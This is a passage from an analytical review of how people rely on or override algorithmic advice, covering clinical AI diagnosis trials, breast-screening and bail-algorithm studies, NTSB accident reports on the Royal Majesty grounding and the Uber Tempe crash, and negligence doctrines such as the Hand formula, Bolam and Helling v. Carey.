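Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how many. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, on cases chosen to be difficult. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions.

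When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if it was hidden. If every match with a visible wrong suggestion were counted as over-reliance, more than two-thirds of those matches might have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

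The assistant helped overall. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the AI and 62.3 per cent without it. But the doctors without the AI were not allowed any reference material, which they would have in a real clinic, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

### Right advice that doctors did not use

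In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians made too little use of GPT-4, a problem that experiments with planted errors can obscure. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Physicians who had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with the usual resources alone. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent. Fully qualified physicians and residents both gained little from access to it.

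Distrust is only one possible explanation. The researchers refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot less than once a month or never. The task matters too. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing instead of diagnosis. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

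Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a customised GPT-4 on the cases from Goh and colleagues' trial. The system analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy doctors took part. They averaged 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. Years of experience made no significant difference.

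The AI was supposed to analyse cases independently, but it often didn't when it received the doctor's diagnoses first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if it had received them, and 3 per cent of the time if it had not. A doctor who took that agreement as confirmation would partly be relying on their own opinion.

Newer models have produced larger gains, but doctors using them still do worse than the models alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult cases.

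| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two rows show scores for diagnostic reasoning, and the third shows how often the right diagnosis was among the top three.

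Bentegeac and colleagues used a judge-advisor design, so they could see when doctors did not take correct advice. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers, a relative AI reliance of 0.48. The trial found no detectable difference in benefit between more and less experienced doctors, but it was too small to rule one out.

Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion, so harmful changes were rare. This does not show how often doctors resisted wrong advice when they received it, because the 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed. They make up about a quarter of the group's answers, which is also the share that was right before the doctors saw any advice.

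Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found a similar loss when they asked 101 generalist physicians to write management plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians often left out its appropriate recommendations and still scored below leading models working alone. Had they added every recommendation from the chat, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's advice in those chats. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because it often counted steps as omitted when a plan implied them but did not state them. Some physicians also used the AI little or not at all.

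### A screening programme with 106,000 women

All these doctors were working on test cases. The Swedish MASAI trial instead randomised about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening. In one group, AI software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read it. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

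Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports them alongside the trial's earlier findings. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer, and using AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

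It may seem odd that AI helps radiologists across a whole screening programme when wrong suggestions mislead them so badly in experiments. But the experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial adds up the results of all its output, right and wrong. An invented example shows how much the AI's error rate matters. Suppose that radiologists without AI find 74 per cent of cancers. With AI, they find 85 per cent of the cancers it flags but only 39 per cent of those it misses, the figure from Yan Chen's experiment. Out of 1,000 cancers, they would find:

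| | No AI | AI misses 10% | AI misses 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | – | 765 of 900 | 552 of 650 |
| Cancers the AI misses | – | 39 of 100 | 137 of 350 |
| Total found | 740 | 804 | 689 |

The radiologists behave the same way in the last two columns, but the AI helps them in one and harms them in the other. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 24 per cent. In Chen's test set, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35 per cent. Readers' overall accuracy on such a set is a poor guide to their accuracy in a clinic where the AI is wrong less often.

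*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI whose errors were its own, not planted by researchers. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI, so it did less harm than a comparison with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would suggest. With the AI's help, 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong and 477 went from wrong to right.

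Experiments differ from routine screening in more than error rates. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that an unusually high share of cancers in a reading list may unconsciously change how readily radiologists raise an alarm. Participants in an experiment also know that no patient depends on their answer. MASAI avoided both problems, but it compared two ways of organising screening, so it cannot show how often a radiologist overlooked a cancer because the software had not marked it. Roughly 80 women in the AI group had a cancer that was found between screening rounds, and the trial's good average result does not show whether anyone read their mammograms carelessly.

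A trial of radiologists who trained without AI also doesn't show how well their skills will last. Sánchez describes a study that tested doctors without AI after they had begun using it routinely for colonoscopies. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. Other things may have changed over the same period, but if the decline is real, using AI may weaken the expertise doctors need to catch its mistakes.

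## Records and accident reports from systems in use

Records from systems in use avoid many of the problems of experiments, such as planted errors and small stakes. But there is no experimenter who knows the right answer to every case.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Records often include the outcome only if the decision-maker chose a particular option. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may learn that the defendant failed to come to court or committed another crime. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether that was necessary. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk-assessment tools in criminal courts, calls this the selective label problem (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Released defendants may not show how detained defendants with the same record would have behaved, because the judge may have noticed something that the record leaves out, such as a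 gang tattoo.

The review also describes an "omitted payoff" problem, which arises when the decision-maker cares about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge may send a low-risk offender to prison as punishment without misjudging the risk.

A hospital's log of dismissed alerts is hard to interpret for similar reasons. In the earlier example of a clinic where bleeds are rare, 33 of the software's 42 flags were false. The dismissal rate alone would not distinguish a radiologist who dismissed only those 33 flags, or 79 per cent, from a colleague who dismissed just as many but missed several bleeds.

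### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to handle unseen outcomes in bail records from a large US city. They studied 37,855 decisions by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. This greatly reduces the problem of judges pursuing other aims.

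An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each kind of misconduct. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new crime, about 16 per cent of cases, and release for everyone else. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because they disagree about who is risky. To isolate disagreements about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, the algorithm was treated as releasing the 85 per cent it scored as safest. Whichever had the lower misconduct rate among the people released was better at predicting misconduct.

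The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others did. The estimate had four steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cut-off.
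2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released all of these defendants.
4. Repeat with other cut-offs, to get a comparison for every judge's release rate.

If all defendants had been released, an estimated 14.7 per cent would have committed misconduct. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent, so the group the judges released was riskier than defendants as a whole. Out of every 100 defendants, 83 were released before trial and about 13.2 of them committed misconduct. Releasing the other 17 would have added only about 1.5 to that number, which implies a misconduct rate of about 9 per cent among the people detained. That figure is rough because the 14.7 per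 cent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point.

At the same release rates, misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by detaining defendants at random, though this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

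These results depend heavily on how the researchers handled the unseen outcomes. Without the random assignment of judges, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, which would have put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. A more cautious version of their method, which extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, still gave a share of at least 87 per cent. When they gave more weight to more harmful offences, the share was 91 per cent.

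Most of the judges therefore relied too little on the algorithm when reliance is scored as an overall rate. The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked, though they did not override it less often. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

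Making every judge follow the algorithm would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also prevent the overrides that improve on it. Exempting only the best judges would be difficult. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half, but even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well any one judge performed. A court considering whether one professional's override was reasonable will rarely have a better record.

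### A recommendation that may shield judges from blame

A judge may also follow a recommendation because doing so is safer for the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this idea in Kentucky, where a new law introduced bail recommendations but left the risk scores unchanged.

Kentucky officials scored defendants by adding up points for things such as pending charges and missed court dates. They could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

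If recommendations matter only because they tell judges about risk, this one should have changed nothing, since judges could already learn the risk level. Albright examined about 131,000 cases and compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by around 40 per cent for those just below. Some of that rise could have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that they had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases, and attributed an increase of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendation itself. (These are relative increases, not percentage points.)

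As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could have learned little about these defendants from the risk level, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face if a released defendant committed misconduct. As McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out, a bail judge's mistakes are visible only when the judge is lenient. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when:

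chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 15 per cent and the blame for it is 10 units. Money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge counts jailing the defendant as a harm of 2 units. The left side is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the judge requires money bail. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 6 units, the left side falls to 0.9 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

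Albright calls this blame "liability", which in the model means damage to the judge's reputation rather than a lawsuit. Albright did not measure blame, and the evidence for it is indirect. Some New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a killing that followed low bail inconsistent with the risk assessment. The Kentucky figures might look much the same if judges were deferring to the legislature or avoiding the effort of giving a reason.

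The increase also does not show that judges had come to trust the algorithm's predictions more. Before the law, judges released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail, although 90 per cent were low or moderate risk. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points. The legislature set the cut-off at 14, which suggests it wanted judges to be more lenient.

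If Albright's explanation is right, a recommendation can make a choice safer for the person making it without making the choice better. It might also discourage people from overriding it when they should. Albright cites a school therapist who was reluctant to let someone go after a tool had rated them high risk.

### Child-welfare staff and miscalculated scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault there produced errors that researchers could later identify. In the bail studies, by contrast, nobody knew at the time which recommendations were wrong.

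From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a computer calculated from county records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A fault made some of the scores wrong, mostly by a small amount. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores staff should have seen.

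Staff investigated about 45 per cent of calls overall, 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags, even though each override needed approval. The 57 per cent figure overstates the influence of the mistaken flags, because staff would have had other reasons to investigate some of these calls.

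Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. These seem to have been good choices, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited and for only 15 per cent of the others. But nobody visited the families whom staff had screened out, so their outcomes are unknown.

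De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they could still look at the county records themselves and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not test either explanation. Access to better information is not always enough, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges and still followed most of the aid's wrong directives. If experience without the tool made the difference, newer staff may not do as well.

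### Modest effects in courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk-assessment tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. In the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a tool's recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without the tool. A review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias.

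The increase in Kentucky was larger, perhaps because the recommendation was much more lenient than judges had been. A tool that mostly recommends what judges would do anyway cannot change many decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find little sign that judges use the tools as a shortcut. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool seems to have declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if users were becoming complacent. But judges who frequently override a tool may still rely on it too much in particular cases.

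### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Court records cover thousands of decisions but show little of what each person noticed or ignored. Accident investigations give much more detail about very few decisions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. Its report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs how a cruise ship carrying 1,509 people strayed 17 nautical miles off course without its officers noticing.

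The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot was not designed to detect the change and kept steering by the estimated position. For more than 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship west of its route while the map on the bridge showed it on course.

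On the second evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. He could not see it clearly because of glare from the setting sun, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. At 10.25 pm the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

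The officers had several ways to discover the error. The GPS display showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. The officers knew what both meant, but all testified that they had not seen either. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the ship's true position when the ship ran aground and had probably been working all along. The radar would have shown Nantucket if the second officer had set it to a range of 12 miles instead of 6. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for use in port. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding.

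Other checks gave false reassurance. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took that position from the GPS. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's estimate. But once the GPS was using dead reckoning, both relied on the same speed and heading data, so they agreed even though both were wrong.

The equipment made the fault easy to miss. The GPS receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and its only audible warning was a series of chirps lasting one second. The installer had not connected an external alarm. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark.

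The system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may have come to think they didn't need a second source. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in monitoring a system that worked flawlessly.

### The death in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines a collision in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

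The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Fortune (2019) reports that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software never correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded the limits set for its braking system. The designers had decided against using emergency braking just to soften an unavoidable impact, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

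The street was lit, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator said soon after the crash that she had been watching the self-driving system's display, but the NTSB found in its final report that she had been looking at her phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit and killed Herzberg, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

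The operator missed a hazard while the car seemed to be driving safely, which is closer to an omission error than to a mistake made by following advice. The NTSB calls this kind of prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Streetsblog (2019) notes that Uber's Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

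For both accidents, investigators found causes in the people, the design and the organisation:

| | *Royal Majesty* | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| People | Officers relied too much on the automation, and the second officer ignored signs that the ship was off course | The operator was looking at her phone, and the pedestrian crossed unsafely |
| Design | The bridge system had faults in its design, installation and operating procedures | The software could not predict the pedestrian's path, and Uber had removed safeguards |
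| Organisation | The cruise line did not train its officers adequately | Uber managed risk poorly and did too little to supervise operators or counter complacency |
| Wider rules | International standards for training and equipment were inadequate | Arizona did too little to oversee testing |

The NTSB gave these causes different weight in the two cases. For the *Royal Majesty*, it included the officers, the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment in the "probable cause". For Tempe, it included only the operator's failure to watch the road and treated Uber's failings as contributing factors. But Uber was in a better position than the operator to fix the software. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

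### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

An accident report can show how over-reliance contributed to harm, but not how common over-reliance is. Suppose GPS fails on 100 voyages. On 98, an officer notices and corrects the course, but on the other two no officer notices and the ship runs aground. Investigators would find over-reliance in both accidents, although officers over-relied on the GPS in only 2 per cent of the failures. If officers had missed all 100 failures, but 98 of the ships had been in safe water, investigators would still have seen two accidents, both involving over-reliance.

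The same limit applies to a study that the NTSB cites, in which poor knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of 100 marine accidents. That figure doesn't show how often poorly trained officers complete a voyage safely. Under-reliance is even harder to count when it only wastes time or money, because there may be no accident to investigate.

Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a missed clue look more obvious than it was. The NTSB made some allowance for this. Less than two hours before the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, fishermen radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed his ship was. The investigators thought it reasonable that he did not respond, because the call did not sound urgent or seem to concern his ship. They did not excuse him for failing to act on his own lookouts' reports.

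This resembles the test for breach in negligence, but the NTSB does not decide who was at fault. US law also prohibits using NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. A claimant in a case like Tempe would therefore need other evidence of what the operator could have seen and what precautions the company should have taken.

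## Legal theory: when following or overriding advice is negligent

To decide whether someone should have taken a precaution, courts have weighed its burden against the harm it would prevent, and they have looked at what others in the same field do. These two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a doctor should have followed an AI's advice.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew had worked on its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull and sank it. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours.

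In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand found that the bargee's presence would not have kept the barge from breaking loose. But a bargee on board would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B):

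skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. In a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, the court required a bargee to be on board only during daylight working hours, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Like a bargee, a doctor who supervises an AI usually has no problem to notice.

An invented example shows how the formula applies to advice. Suppose an AI screens patients for a disease that 1 per cent of them have. It flags 90 per cent of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). A missed case costs $100,000. For $200, the doctor can take a second look, which catches half of the cases that the doctor would otherwise miss. Out of 1,000 patients:

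| | AI flags | AI clears |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 9 | 1 |
| Patients without it | 99 | 891 |
| Risk of disease | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Expected loss that a second look prevents | about $4,170 | about $56 |
| Cost of a second look | $200 | $200 |

A second look prevents an expected loss of the risk × $100,000 × 0.5, because it catches only half of the missed cases. Under the formula, a doctor is negligent for dismissing a flag without a second look, but not for accepting an all-clear without one.

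Eleven out of twelve flags are false, so a doctor who dismissed every flag without checking it would usually be right, but would still be careless each time. An experimenter who scored each case separately would count most of those dismissals as appropriate reliance.

These figures assume that the doctor's own reading adds no information. Suppose the doctor finds 70 per cent of cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy patients, with errors independent of the AI's. If the AI flags a patient and the doctor sees nothing wrong, the risk is 2.9 per cent. A second look then saves about $1,470, still far more than it costs.

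### The error rates a user must know

In this example, a second look is worth the $200 if the risk of disease is above 0.4 per cent. The risk after an all-clear depends on how many cases the AI misses. If the AI found only 60 per cent of cases instead of 90 per cent, that risk would be 0.45 per cent and a second look would save about $223. The doctor would then have to check every patient the AI cleared.

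The AI's overall accuracy would hardly change, falling from 90 to 89.7 per cent, because so few patients have the disease. A doctor who knew only the overall accuracy could not tell whether an all-clear needed checking. The doctor would also need to know how common the disease is. If the original AI were used in a clinic where 5 per cent of patients had the disease, a second look after an all-clear would save about $291.

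Even doctors who know the rates may combine them wrongly. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 9 per cent false-positive rate for a disease that 1 per cent of patients have. A patient who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease, but a doctor who ignores how rare it is might estimate 90 per cent. In the example above, that mistake would not change whether a $200 second look is worthwhile, but it would make a $10,000 biopsy that catches half of missed cases seem to save $45,000 when it would save about $4,170.

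### What the formula leaves out

An AI can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. Suppose it finds 95 per cent of cases in nine-tenths of patients but only 45 per cent in the other tenth, who were rare in its training data. Its overall sensitivity is still 90 per cent. A second look after an all-clear saves about $28 in the larger group and $307 in the smaller one, so only the smaller group needs it. The formula can account for this if someone has measured the AI's sensitivity in each group.

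Berz also objects to letting gains for most patients outweigh harm to a few. The formula weighs an injury like any other loss, whoever suffers it. English law separately protects patients by requiring doctors to tell them about risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. Berz argues that if an AI is known to perform worse for a patient's group, the doctor may have to disclose that, however burdensome a second look would be.

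English judges weigh much the same factors as Hand, along with the social value of the defendant's activity, but they do not use a formula. Berz adds that the calculation cannot be done if nobody can estimate the risk, as is often the case with an opaque system.

### Custom in ordinary trades

Hand had considered the role of custom fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Other tugs had received weather forecasts and taken shelter. The two tugs' radios belonged to their masters and were not working. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

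The tugs' owner could therefore argue that it had done what most of the trade did. Hand replied that careful practice is usually common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable and gave great protection, so the owner was liable for not providing one.

A radio forecast, like an AI's suggested diagnosis, helps only if someone acts on it. The master of one tug testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. A patient who sues a hospital for not having an AI would also have to show that the doctor would have followed its advice. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, doctors whose first answer was wrong adopted GPT-5's correct answer only 48 per cent of the time. An average from difficult kidney cases would not decide an individual claim, but a figure below half suggests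 that causation could be hard to prove.

### Custom in medicine

For much of the twentieth century, US law gave doctors more protection than it gave tug owners. Peters (2024) explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that legal scholars believed customary practice set the standard for doctors. The two justifications for this rule were that lay jurors should not condemn what most doctors do and that doctors can be trusted to put patients first.

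Peters, who advised the drafters of a proposed replacement rule, argues that judging doctors by what doctors usually do protects obsolete methods and threatens doctors who adopt better ones early. For example, fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. By 2000, about 40 per cent of states had moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do instead of what doctors usually do.

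English law takes a middle position. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints. They were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted their method. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor can therefore follow a minority practice without being negligent, but a court can reject even a common practice if its supporters cannot defend it. Berz notes that courts have done so when a doctor failed to refer a patient for available tests despite a small risk of serious harm.

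Justice Hunter's opinion in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) went much further. Barbara Helling had consulted two ophthalmologists for years before one of them tested her for glaucoma. By then she was 32 and had lost most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still held the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

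If the loss were $100,000, as in the earlier example, a perfect test for a one-in-25,000 risk would prevent an expected loss of only $4 per patient. Blindness might cost far more, but the court did not calculate the expected loss. It reasoned that the one patient with the disease deserved the same protection as older patients. In a concurring opinion, Justice Utter wrote that the doctors had acted reasonably by their profession's standards and that the result came close to strict liability (liability without fault). The court later upheld the rule in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), despite a new state law.

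In the example, a patient whom the AI clears still has a one in 892 risk of disease, about 28 times the risk in *Helling*. A court that followed *Helling* might therefore require a second look, even though the Hand formula does not. The hospital could reply that the test in *Helling* was cheap and conclusive, while the second look costs $200 and misses half of the remaining cases.

### The 2024 restatement

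The replacement on which Peters advised comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Its "restatements" summarise US law and recommend improvements, and courts often cite them. In May 2024 it approved its first restatement on medical malpractice. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the new standard as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Under this standard, customary practice is relevant but does not bind the jury. An official comment describes *Helling* as "anomalous".

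Under the restatement, a doctor who complied with an official practice guideline can use it to support a defence, but a patient cannot use a guideline to establish a breach. A medical society's recommendation of an AI tool would therefore help defend doctors who used the tool, but would not establish a breach by those who didn't.

The relevant circumstances include the resources available where the doctor works, so a small rural clinic might not have to use a tool that a teaching hospital should. The restatement's practical effect is uncertain. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect states to adopt it unevenly and many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

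### Following and overriding, right and wrong

A doctor can follow or override advice, and the advice can be correct or wrong. Following correct advice or overriding wrong advice seldom leads to a claim under any of these tests, because the choice usually does not harm the patient.

In the two harmful cases, the answer depends on the test:

| Test | Doctor followed wrong advice | Doctor overrode right advice |
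|---|---|---|
| Hand formula, with the example's figures | Not negligent to accept a false all-clear without a second look | Negligent to dismiss a true flag without a second look |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | Usual practice is evidence of care, but a court can demand more checking | Usual practice is evidence of care, but a court can find that the profession has lagged |
| Traditional medical custom (US) | Negligent if the advice led away from usual care | Not negligent if the doctor gave usual care |
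| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* | Not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have followed it, on logical grounds | Not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have overridden it, on logical grounds |
| *Helling* | Negligent if a cheap, harmless, conclusive test would have exposed the error | Negligent if such a test would have confirmed the advice |
| 2024 restatement | Depends on whether peers regard following it as competent; complying with a guideline helps the doctor | Depends on whether peers regard the override as competent; a guideline cannot establish breach |

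While a profession is divided about a new tool, the English test may excuse both a doctor who follows the tool's wrong advice and one who overrides its correct advice. The traditional US rule makes overriding unusual advice the legally safer choice.

That rule probably matters more for treatment than for diagnosis. A profession can have a usual dose of a drug and a usual way of reading a scan, but not a usual answer to whether a particular scan shows a bleed.

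### Does custom discourage good advice?

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers eight scenarios that differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right and whether the doctor follows it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the paper concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and an injury resulted. The "safest" way to use AI was therefore to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway.

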